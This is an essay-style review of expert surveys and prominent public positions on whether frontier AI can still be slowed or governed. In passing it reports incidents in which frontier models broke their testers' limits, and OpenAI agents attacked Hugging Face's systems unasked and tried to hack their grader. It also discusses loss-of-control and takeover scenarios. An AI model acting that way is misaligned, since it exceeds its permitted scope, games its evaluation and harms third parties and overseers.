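Events moved faster than the median forecast. The US issued its directive against two Anthropic models two days after the survey closed, but this did not count because the models were already public. Weeks later, the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* described a US government decision to restrict access to OpenAI's new model. This case is much closer to what LEAP asked about because it concerned a model's first release, and the Forecasting Research Institute had already said it would watch GPT-5.6 for this reason. Whether it counts may depend on whether the government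 restricted the release or only asked OpenAI to do so. If it counts, an event that the median expert gave a 25 percent chance of happening by 2028 took place within weeks. The panel underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics and programming, and it may also have underestimated how fast a worried government can act.

A single restriction would not show that governance is keeping pace, though. The question requires only that one government restrict one model, for any length of time. The US restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks.

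### National security professionals

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed people who would have to respond if AI became a security emergency. It invited 350 national security practitioners, and 111 completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87 percent had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Respondents included retired generals and former under secretaries. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, funded the survey. The researchers recruited through professional networks and acknowledge that the sample probably contains too many people who already regard AI as an important policy issue.

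The median respondent gave a 33 percent probability that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent, so describing 33 percent as a shared view would be misleading. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), misstates the result as "33% expected that scenario to occur". A median of 33 percent means that half the respondents gave a figure at least that high, not that a third of them expected to lose control of AI. The share who gave a probability above one half could be larger or smaller than a third.

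It is also unclear what respondents took "outside human control" to mean. The press release describes a situation with no way to regain control, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues omit that condition when they report the result. In the summer of 2026, after the survey closed, several frontier models broke through the limits their testers had set and acted against real computer systems. Those incidents might already count under a loose reading of the phrase, but they clearly don't if it requires that control be impossible to regain.

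The answers suggest that many respondents think people could lose control of AI without millions dying. While 87 percent gave a probability of 10 percent or more that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, only 26 percent gave a probability that high that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Many may be picturing a local loss of control or a slow surrender of decisions to machines. In a separate question, 39 percent ranked that slow surrender among the three greatest threats AI poses to national security.

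The respondents criticized institutions more for their speed than for their technology. Asked for the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats, 59 percent named speed of response, 48 percent legal and regulatory frameworks, and 38 percent coordination between government and companies. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Others complained that the government has too few technical staff and no independent way to test AI systems, so officials have to rely on what the companies tell them.

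Their timelines help explain their impatience. The median respondent's best guess for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains was 2032. LEAP's median expert gave 2050 as the middle estimate, even after assuming that AGI arrives this century. The definitions differ, but probably not by enough to explain the 18-year gap. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say their respondents' date is close to what professional forecasters predict, but they cite two sources with early dates. If LEAP's experts are right, the national security establishment has considerably longer to reform itself than its members believe.

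Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write in their overview that respondents "were clear" that no institutional mechanism exists for acting on a warning sign that people were losing control of AI. They list this among the points of agreement in optional written comments, but do not say how many respondents raised it. The point is still serious for anyone hoping that an accident would prompt governments to act, because a warning helps only if some official has the authority to act on it and has agreed beforehand what would count as one. Respondents were also evenly split on whether reliable warning signs would come before human-level AI, with 39 percent confident and 39 percent sceptical.

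### What European experts wanted and what they expected

The gap between what experts want from governance and what they expect is clearest in an older and much smaller study. Between April and June 2024, the Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki ran a Policy Delphi, a multi-round survey designed to map policy disagreements rather than produce a consensus forecast. It invited 203 experts on European digital policy, and 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025, *Governing rapid technological change*). Most were academics, officials, or staff of think tanks and campaign groups, and only three came from industry.

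The researchers asked participants to rate statements about the future twice, once for how probable they were and once for how desirable.

| Statement | Rated likely | Rated desirable |
|---|---|---|
| AI will develop too fast over ten years for governments to keep up, leaving regulatory gaps | 81% | 0% |
| Safety concerns will lead to severe restrictions on larger and more capable models in the next few years | 14% | 48% |
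| Treaties or international bodies will provide robust global AI governance by the end of the decade | 28% | 86% |

About 22 people rated these statements, so each person accounts for four or five percentage points, and the 28 percent who thought global governance likely were six people. But nearly everyone wanted international governance and few expected to get it, and that gap is too large to be an accident of who answered. Ojanen and colleagues think talk of an AI race is partly responsible, because it makes any policy that might mean "losing" look unrealistic.

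Some participants disputed the idea that law is too slow. One called it an old argument that is "not universally true", since regulation sets out values that new technologies must meet and does not have to respond to each invention. Another was more hopeful about the AI Act because it includes ways to change the law, though past updates had been slow. When the researchers asked what would keep EU rules useful as AI changed, 84 percent rated sufficient resources for enforcement authorities as important, a higher share than for any feature of the law's drafting, including its definition of AI. If they are right, Europe's ability to keep up depends largely on budgets and staffing, which governments can change in any year.

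Ojanen and colleagues also say that some of the panel's forecasts have proved correct, such as the absence of concrete safety restrictions on large models. That was a fair reading in 2025. The American restrictions of June 2026 make it less certain, although they limited access for only a few weeks and the panel had severe restrictions in mind.

### Is governance still possible?

No published survey of AI experts appears to include a direct question about whether it is too late to shape frontier AI. Experts who expect governments to fail may think that success was never possible, or that it is still possible but politicians will waste the chance. In either case, they would give the same answer to the questions above.

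A few results help distinguish these views. More than 70 percent of CFR's respondents thought a serious accident would substantially change their forecast for international governance, which suggests that most see the outcome as still open. However, more coherent rules would not necessarily be strong enough to change what developers build.

The national security professionals rated how effective various measures would be against catastrophic risks from AI. About three quarters rated model testing and evaluation 4 or 5 out of 5, and about seven in ten did so for technical safeguards. International coordination came last, at 44 percent. The high ratings for testing suggest that these respondents don't believe AI is already beyond influence. Their doubts are mostly about countries acting together, and CFR's respondents and the European panel were pessimistic about that too.

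In the same survey, 42 respondents, mostly cybersecurity specialists, answered extra questions about AI agents that can carry out cyber operations. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 85 percent wanted oversight in place before AI reached a set of advanced capabilities. Yet 92 percent said that existing systems could already discover software vulnerabilities on their own, and 82 percent said that these systems could match human experts on specific tasks. Their answers suggest that it is already too late to put oversight in place first for at least some of the capabilities they were worried about. Even so, 93 percent favoured some kind of regulatory standard.

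The nearest thing to a direct question comes from Axios' *Exclusive survey* (2023), which covered 213 computer science professors at leading American universities. About one in six said that AI should not or could not be regulated. That answer combines two opinions, because a professor who opposes regulation on principle may be sure that it would work. At most about one in six therefore thought regulation impossible, and some of those may have thought it had always been impossible rather than that the chance had passed. Their answers are also more than three years old, and the systems they were judging were far weaker than today's.

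In September 2025, Live Science asked its readers whether AI should be allowed to surpass human intelligence. Of the 1,787 people who voted, 46 percent said that we must stop AI development now, and another 30 percent said that we should delay it until there are proper safeguards. Most of those voters presumably thought that stopping or delaying it was still possible. Headlines suggest that the public is more willing than experts to say it is too late. The article reporting this poll, *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'*, has a headline saying that readers believe it is too late to stop AI, but that claim comes from the comments under the poll.

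## What do AI researchers want done about the pace?

AI researchers disagree about how fast AI should develop, but support for a slower pace appears to have grown since 2023. More than half of the researchers in a survey reported in November 2026 favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, and well over a thousand employees of AI companies have asked the US government to help create the means to slow it. The surveys mostly record researchers' preferences. The employees also said that the world does not yet have the tools to slow the whole frontier, which is not the same as saying it is too late.

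### From an even split to a majority

Researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey were split almost evenly on the pace of AI progress. According to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is*, about 35 percent wanted slower progress, a similar share wanted faster progress, and 27 percent were content with the current speed. Of all respondents, 15.6 percent wanted "much faster" progress, three times the share that wanted "much slower" progress.

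In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked researchers whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten said no and 29 percent said yes. Four in ten may overstate the share who wanted AI to slow down, since someone who was happy with the speed of 2024 could also reject "as quickly as possible".

The majority reported in November 2026 is therefore a striking change, if the figures are comparable. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, summarises the result as more than half favouring "slowing or stopping" frontier development. The summary omits the sample size, response rate and question wording, and does not report whether the researchers thought a slowdown feasible. A stop is a very different policy from a modest slowdown, and because the summary gives only their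 combined share, the majority could include very few people who want a stop.

Sandle also writes that unease about the pace has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. That was already true in 2023, when about a third of AI Impacts' respondents wanted slower progress. The American public leans the same way. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that view among most US adults, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

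Some researchers care more about what developers build than about how fast they build it. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77 percent prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. A government could act on that preference without limiting the pace of development.

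### What worried researchers in 2024

O'Donovan and colleagues carried out the UCL survey, which they believe is the largest of AI researchers so far. They invited 99,516 authors, chosen at random from 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI-related fields. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. Their reported response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the survey. Only 5.3 percent finished it, and the analysis uses 4,260 responses, from 4.3 percent of those invited.

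These researchers were mostly positive about AI. Eighty-seven percent thought its benefits outweighed or equaled its risks, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater, compared with 28 percent in a survey of the UK public.

The team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 free-text answers into categories. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and the effect on jobs (7.1 percent). Only 3 percent named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. Karanam's piece on the survey is titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence.

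The survey does not support such a strong conclusion. The question covered only each researcher's greatest worry, so it does not measure their other worries. Someone who thinks AI has a 5 percent chance of causing human extinction may still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Every category was below 11 percent, so the same reasoning would imply that researchers are unconcerned about all of them.

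The categories also split related fears. A separate 4 percent named alignment and control, meaning whether AI will act in human interests and stay under human direction. If no answer fell into both groups, they would total 7 percent, about the same as jobs. Not everyone who worries about control expects extinction, but the phrase "normal technology" plays down their concern. The same survey found that 51 percent thought AGI inevitable, according to Tech Brew. It is hard to see how they could also regard AI as an ordinary technology.

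Even so, the survey is good evidence that extinction was not most researchers' main concern in 2024, and that the best-known warnings were not typical of the field.

### Why the surveys give such different pictures

Much of the difference between the surveys' results comes from the wording of their questions. AI Impacts asked researchers directly for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and the median answer in 2023 was 5 percent. UCL's 3 percent is a share of people, so both figures could be correct for the same group.

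Critics say that asking directly about extinction makes the danger seem more plausible. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read AI Impacts' questions and declined to take part. He objected that some told respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that can outperform people at every task. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that four different wordings produced similar answers, with a median of 5 percent for three and 10 percent for the other. This is a fair answer to the charge that one odd phrase produced the result, but all four questions mentioned extinction, so comparing them cannot show what happens when nobody mentions it.

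An open question doesn't suggest answers to respondents, but it has the opposite weakness of favouring whatever they have heard about recently. One example answer that UCL published was about fake videos influencing how people vote, a natural thing to think of in a year of major elections.

Survey results also depend on who responds. Dietterich's refusal suggests that people who dislike questions about extinction may drop out of surveys that ask them, which would raise the reported risk. More than nine in ten of the people UCL invited never started its survey, and nobody knows how their views differ. UCL also defined its population broadly to include scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Seventy-seven percent of its respondents worked at universities or research organisations, so its results are weak evidence of what staff at frontier companies think.

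Surveys of AI safety leaders are at the other extreme. One from 2026 surveyed 59 people at the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for prominent figures in existential risk and AI safety. People come to such events because they already think the danger is serious. A participant in one survey of this kind described the group as heavily selected for shared beliefs, and some attendees answered after reading memos that stressed the risk of people using AI to seize power. The answers help show what that community thinks, but they are no guide to what AI researchers in general want.

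The third difference is that the UCL survey closed more than two years before the one Sandle reports, and AI improved enormously in between. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic AI researcher, gives some idea of how this has affected universities. Academics had learned to distrust predictions after the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation because it had overpromised. According to the essay, they are still more cautious than safety specialists, but it is now very hard to find a concrete task they are sure AI will not manage soon. Some expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task before long, yet "otherwise seem to live their lives as before".

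This is one person's impression, partly from an event that an AI safety nonprofit organised. It fits the direction of the surveys, and opinion has probably changed since 2024, but nobody can say how large the change is until someone asks similar samples the same question in different years.

### What employees of AI companies asked for

The people who build frontier models have the most direct influence over the pace. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control it. They added that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical methods and institutions needed to control the speed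 of automated AI development.

The signatories did not ask any company to slow down now. Their letter sets no target speed, deadline or conditions for using the tools, and they promised nothing about their own work. The government could grant the whole request without slowing AI development. Information Age missed this when it reported that researchers had "begged the US government to slow down AI development".

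Fortune (2026) called the letter's wording "notably careful and slightly vague" and suggested the regulatory climate might be the reason, since the government had just restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Vague wording also lets people with different aims sign the same letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that one signatory at OpenAI called for a coordinated slowdown as a matter of survival. Others may only want the option in case it is needed later. All the signatories therefore want the option to slow down, but a smaller, unknown number want to use it today.

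A petition also doesn't record who declined to sign, so it cannot show what share of employees agree. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list made on 28 July, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. A later version of *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,386. The named signatories include people with authority, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, so the petition was not simply a protest by junior staff against their managers.

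According to the letter, a coordinated slowdown is not yet possible because the tools for it do not exist, but it could become possible if governments built them. It might never become possible if AI research is automated first, so the signatories wanted work on the tools to begin before anyone had agreed to use them.

### Why people who want a slower pace keep working

Some researchers ask for a way to slow AI down while continuing to advance it, and they see no conflict because they expect great benefits as well as great risks. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which about 41 percent expected both. Most academics would also change very little by stopping, since their work does not set the pace of frontier development.

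For employees of the leading companies, the main obstacle to slowing down is coordination. Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody raced. A company that slows down alone loses customers and investment while its rivals carry on. The sums involved make this worse, since roughly 40 percent of the stock market's value is tied to AI, according to Axios.

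A researcher who resigns alone has a similar problem. They give up a salary and a say in how the company handles safety, and the company can usually replace them. Their resignation can still draw publicity. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) describes how Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September drew widespread attention to AI safety. But such publicity fades if a dozen people resign one at a time, whereas a dozen key people leaving on the same day could delay a project.

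*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, tries to solve this with a conditional pledge. The first step would be a survey of staff at frontier companies. Researchers would then promise to stop work, but only once the number of pledges reached an agreed level. They would be able to see when the total was getting close, so that they could prepare.

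Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, and 600 of them would walk out if at least half of their colleagues came too. Without a pledge, all 600 stay, because none of them knows that the other 599 would join. If they can sign a pledge that takes effect only once half the researchers have signed, all 600 can do so without immediate consequences, and the walkout happens. If only 400 are willing, the pledge never takes effect and nobody loses a job over a failed walkout.

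The pledge works for people who would stop if others did, but not for those who would rather keep their own jobs while others stop, which is the temptation in a true prisoner's dilemma. When the trigger came, nobody could force the pledgers to resign. The pledge would also be hard for others to rely on if many of the names were anonymous. Almost a quarter of the early signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* withheld their names from a letter that asked very little of their employers, and a promise to walk out would presumably make people more nervous.

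The proposal would count seven companies as frontier developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, but its author is unsure whether to keep the Chinese ones. Including them might make the trigger impossible to reach, because Chinese researchers may be less willing or able to take part. Leaving them out might put off Western researchers, because they would be handing the lead to a rival. A pledge among employees does not remove this difficulty, which the companies also face.

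The author argues that the early steps would be useful even without a walkout. That is plausible, because a survey would let worried researchers learn how many colleagues agree with them. *Pacing the Frontier* has already done some of this in public, and one prominent signatory gave that as a reason for signing. The threat of a walkout, however, depends on companies needing their researchers. As AI systems take over more of the research, a company could lose more of its staff without slowing down, so the threat will weaken if the signatories are right about where AI is heading.

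## What do prominent experts say in public, and what are their reasons?

Well-known experts take roughly five positions in public. Some say it is too late, or nearly too late, to shape frontier AI. Others say there is still time, but only for drastic action. A third group says nobody can prevent superintelligence, though governments and companies can delay it. Some critics reply that there is no such deadline, and others that acting early is the greater danger. Several of the best-known pessimists do not hold the first position, and the experts' estimates of the danger explain less of their disagreement than one might expect.

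### Too late, or nearly

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work on neural networks, comes close to saying that time has run out. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview from 6 October, reports that he thinks people may have only one or two years left to prepare regulation and safety testing. His estimate assumes that models keep improving quickly and begin to help develop their successors. Hinton wants governments to regulate frontier AI like new drugs, requiring developers to prove a model safe to independent assessors before releasing it.

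According to Huxiu, Hinton also thinks nobody can stop AI, because it is too useful in science, medicine and education and too much money depends on it. But he has not given up on regulating it.

His later remarks fit this. *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton* (Booth, 2026) reports Hinton's opinion that humans might have been better off never developing AI. This regret about the past doesn't imply that nothing can be done now. In *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), he sees a "significant chance" that AI will exterminate humanity, but adds that "we still have a lot of things we could do" to prevent it.

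Hinton has been wrong about timing before. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still need them. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang has also attacked Hinton's predictions, though Huang runs Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies and would lose from a slowdown. The radiology mistake is weak evidence against Hinton's current warning, because reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job and hospitals change slowly. The window he describes depends on AI speeding up its own development, which can happen inside a few companies.

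Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, are gloomier about what would happen if anyone built it. They helped write *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which argues that AI will not stop improving at the human level, that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones, and that building such a system would be lethally dangerous. They expect human extinction if anyone builds it with anything like today's methods. But they write that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" can avert this. They can consistently believe that it is not too late because they are almost certain of disaster only if someone builds superintelligence.

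An argument with four steps is less likely to be right than any one of them. If a reader gave each step an 85 percent chance of being right, assuming the previous ones were, the conclusion would have only about a 52 percent chance. Most people would still consider that a good reason for drastic action.

Fatalism may be strongest inside the AI companies. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told *TIME* about an atmosphere of "almost resignation" in which colleagues accept that the race is happening and try to make their own work as safe as possible. Bengio's *'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026) quotes this description. It is one person's impression, but if it is accurate, many of the people best placed to stop the race think they can't. That belief is partly self-fulfilling, because people don't organise to stop something they consider unstoppable.

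### Still time for drastic action

David Krueger, who teaches AI at the University of Montreal, wants an "immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development". Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Human extinction 'just a matter of time'*, reports that Krueger welcomed industry proposals to slow down but thought they did not go far enough or fast enough. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, asks for a ban on superintelligence and urges governments not to wait for another warning shot. This is narrower than Krueger's moratorium because companies could keep building better models up to some limit, but someone would have to set that limit before a developer crossed it.

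Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and was then chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, has given the clearest reason for not waiting. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent, and expects people's actions over the next two to ten years to decide the outcome. The figure is rough and reflects researchers' continuing disagreement about basic questions of AI's future and safety. Irving doesn't expect them to agree until it is too late to change course, and therefore wants a pause now.

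This argument is an extreme form of the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, because the decisive evidence arrives together with the harm. It is most convincing about whether people could control a superintelligence, since nobody can test that without building one. It is less convincing about how AI agents behave when they escape supervision, because researchers learned something about that from the incidents of summer 2026 while they could still use it. The range of two to ten years also matters, because if the true figure is ten, a pause today might come years before it was needed, and its drawbacks would start immediately.

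Coxon gave the case for drastic action its largest audience. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Coxon's posts accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon was more tentative about the remedy, writing that a solution might require steps with serious drawbacks, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities (paddo, *I Agree With Jacob*, 2026). Such a ban would be much milder than Krueger's indefinite moratorium.

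Coxon worked on training models rather than on safety, and spent most of the three years Coxon described at OpenAI. According to Paddo, Coxon left Anthropic before receiving any shares. Giving up that money is some evidence that Coxon is sincere, but it isn't evidence that Coxon's views are correct.

Support from colleagues is better evidence. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI act as people intend) at Anthropic. Hubinger agreed with Coxon, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 percent, and said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) also agreed and wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety.

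Marketing is a poor explanation for a senior Anthropic employee announcing that the company has no plan. Sceptics sometimes dismiss such warnings as a way to make AI seem all-powerful, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, but that motive might better explain a company's general talk of danger.

Opponents of a stop usually point to rivalry with China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that week that "we can't pause" because China would not. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raises a different objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. In his view, the models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone much, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.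 He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

That argument now supports Krueger's position. If researchers can learn so much from today's models, they could study them for years without building stronger ones. Amodei could answer that today's models may in turn be poor guides to the next generation, but then people could use the same excuse to build every later generation.

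### Delay to 2040

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its scenario *AI 2027*, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Under the proposal, the major powers would make a deal, and the United States and China would verify that both were keeping to it. Several companies in several countries would then develop AI slowly and in the open, instead of racing in secret.

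Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the proposal, wants companies to disclose everything except the trained parameters of their models, so that outsiders can check their work. He supports the delay because it would give society longer to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence raises. His co-author Thomas Larsen wants development to take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

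Kokotajlo admits that the audience is "probably not going to listen". A delay is still possible, but this limits what the proposal can achieve, because it needs two rival governments to act and a willing company can't carry out part of it alone.

In the short term, the group's position is closer to Krueger's than the date 2040 suggests. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States should resume, but only as fast as it needs to stay ahead. Unlike Krueger, who would stop indefinitely, Lifland would resume once researchers knew with high confidence how to build advanced AI safely.

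### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei wants AI development to slow down but not pause. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. By September he had decided that AI companies also had to slow down.

Amodei gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets, which had nothing to do with their task. They also tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm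 could be able to take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The September essay proposes three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

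In November, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes people can build it safely. He instead proposes a law that would include a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An expert agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days as an experiment.

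Lifland estimates that if the legal wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, but they are far below the year or two that Amodei hopes for. To achieve that much delay, the legal wait would have to be several times longer, or other measures would have to provide most of it.

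Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days almost absurd. Häggström compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour doesn't help and the driver has to stop. If, for the sake of argument, six more generations of Anthropic's Claude models follow once AI starts improving itself, Häggström calculates that waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days in total. That probably overstates the delay, since the company could keep using its older models for research during each wait.

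The more basic dispute is about how long it will take to make AI safe. Lifland thinks it will take many years, longer than America's lead over China, so the United States could not get enough time by slowing down on its own. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that he asserts this more than he argues for it. The objection is strong because Amodei's case against stopping depends on a fairly short delay being enough to make AI safe to build, and the head of alignment science at his own company says there is no plan yet for superintelligence.

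### Who gains from a slower pace?

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to serve itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had raised a related concern in September from a very different political position. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial races are dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning this one and preparing to sell shares, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all.

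The charge of self-interest fits some parts of the plan better than others. Large companies can afford mandatory tests and outside evaluators more easily than a newcomer can. The waiting period would fall hardest on whichever company had the best model, so it would be an odd rule for the leader to choose out of self-interest. But a slowdown that all companies joined would tend to preserve their current ranking, with Anthropic near the top. Investors do not seem to have feared the plan. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news.

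In Axios, New York legislator Alex Bores makes almost the opposite complaint, that technology companies ask for rules in public while paying lobbyists to defeat them. He cites OpenAI's efforts against mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Both complaints could be right if companies want regulation only on their own terms. They are reasons to have someone other than the companies write the law, but they don't establish whether a waiting period would reduce the danger.

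Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, also wants AI to slow down but doesn't trust the companies to do it. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that he wants AI safeguards like those on nuclear arms. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given on 23 September, he said that the companies admit their products carry catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solution.

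Two weeks later Bengio urged researchers who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. He doesn't expect sufficient regulation in time, even though the companies ask for it, and thinks no company or country is prepared to build AI safely. The obvious objection is that this would leave the companies with fewer cautious people. Bengio grants that staff have access to information and resources that outsiders lack, but replies that the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough and that they sometimes put shipping the next model ahead of it.

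Bengio also has a stake in the answer because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. He uses his letter to recruit as well as to warn, telling readers that LawZero needs "people like you", but that doesn't make his advice wrong.

### No single deadline

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the idea of a race towards a point of no return. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products companies build with them, and people's adoption of those products. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. For example,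 factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work.

If AI spreads like this, governments can deal with most harms as they appear. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend making society more resilient to shocks. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence could make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, partly by concentrating power. They also wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book criticising exaggerated claims about AI, so their reputations depend on scepticism as much as Yudkowsky's depends on alarm.

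The mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 do not refute them, because those were advances in capability, which they expected to outpace adoption. The Hugging Face attack is harder for them to explain, because OpenAI's agents could break into another company without customers adopting them first. Slow adoption gives society time to prepare for AI's effects on jobs or schools, but it offers little protection against an AI system that causes harm from inside its developer's computers.

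A defender of the essay could point out that the attack did little damage and that companies responded by pausing some of their tests and adding safeguards, which is how people normally make a technology safer. This is a good answer if the incidents stay small enough to learn from. Amodei predicts that they won't stay that small over the following six to twelve months, so there should be some evidence about who was right by late 2027.

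Others dispute the idea that superintelligence is inevitable. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticises technology "prophets" who present it as certain and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Karpf writes that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because technologies develop where the money is and regulation changes where the money goes. This is a useful correction to the view that the race is inevitable, but it doesn't show that there is no deadline. Krueger also thinks people can still choose, which is why he wants a moratorium now.

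### The danger of acting too early

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard argued that controls on developing AI could do more harm than AI itself. He opposed a proposal to license the most powerful models. He argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on safety must therefore limit the public to restricted services, while a few companies keep full access. Howard argued that if AI becomes extremely powerful, those companies will too. They can use their models to build better ones, and people who want power will try to steal the models or take over the organisations that own them.

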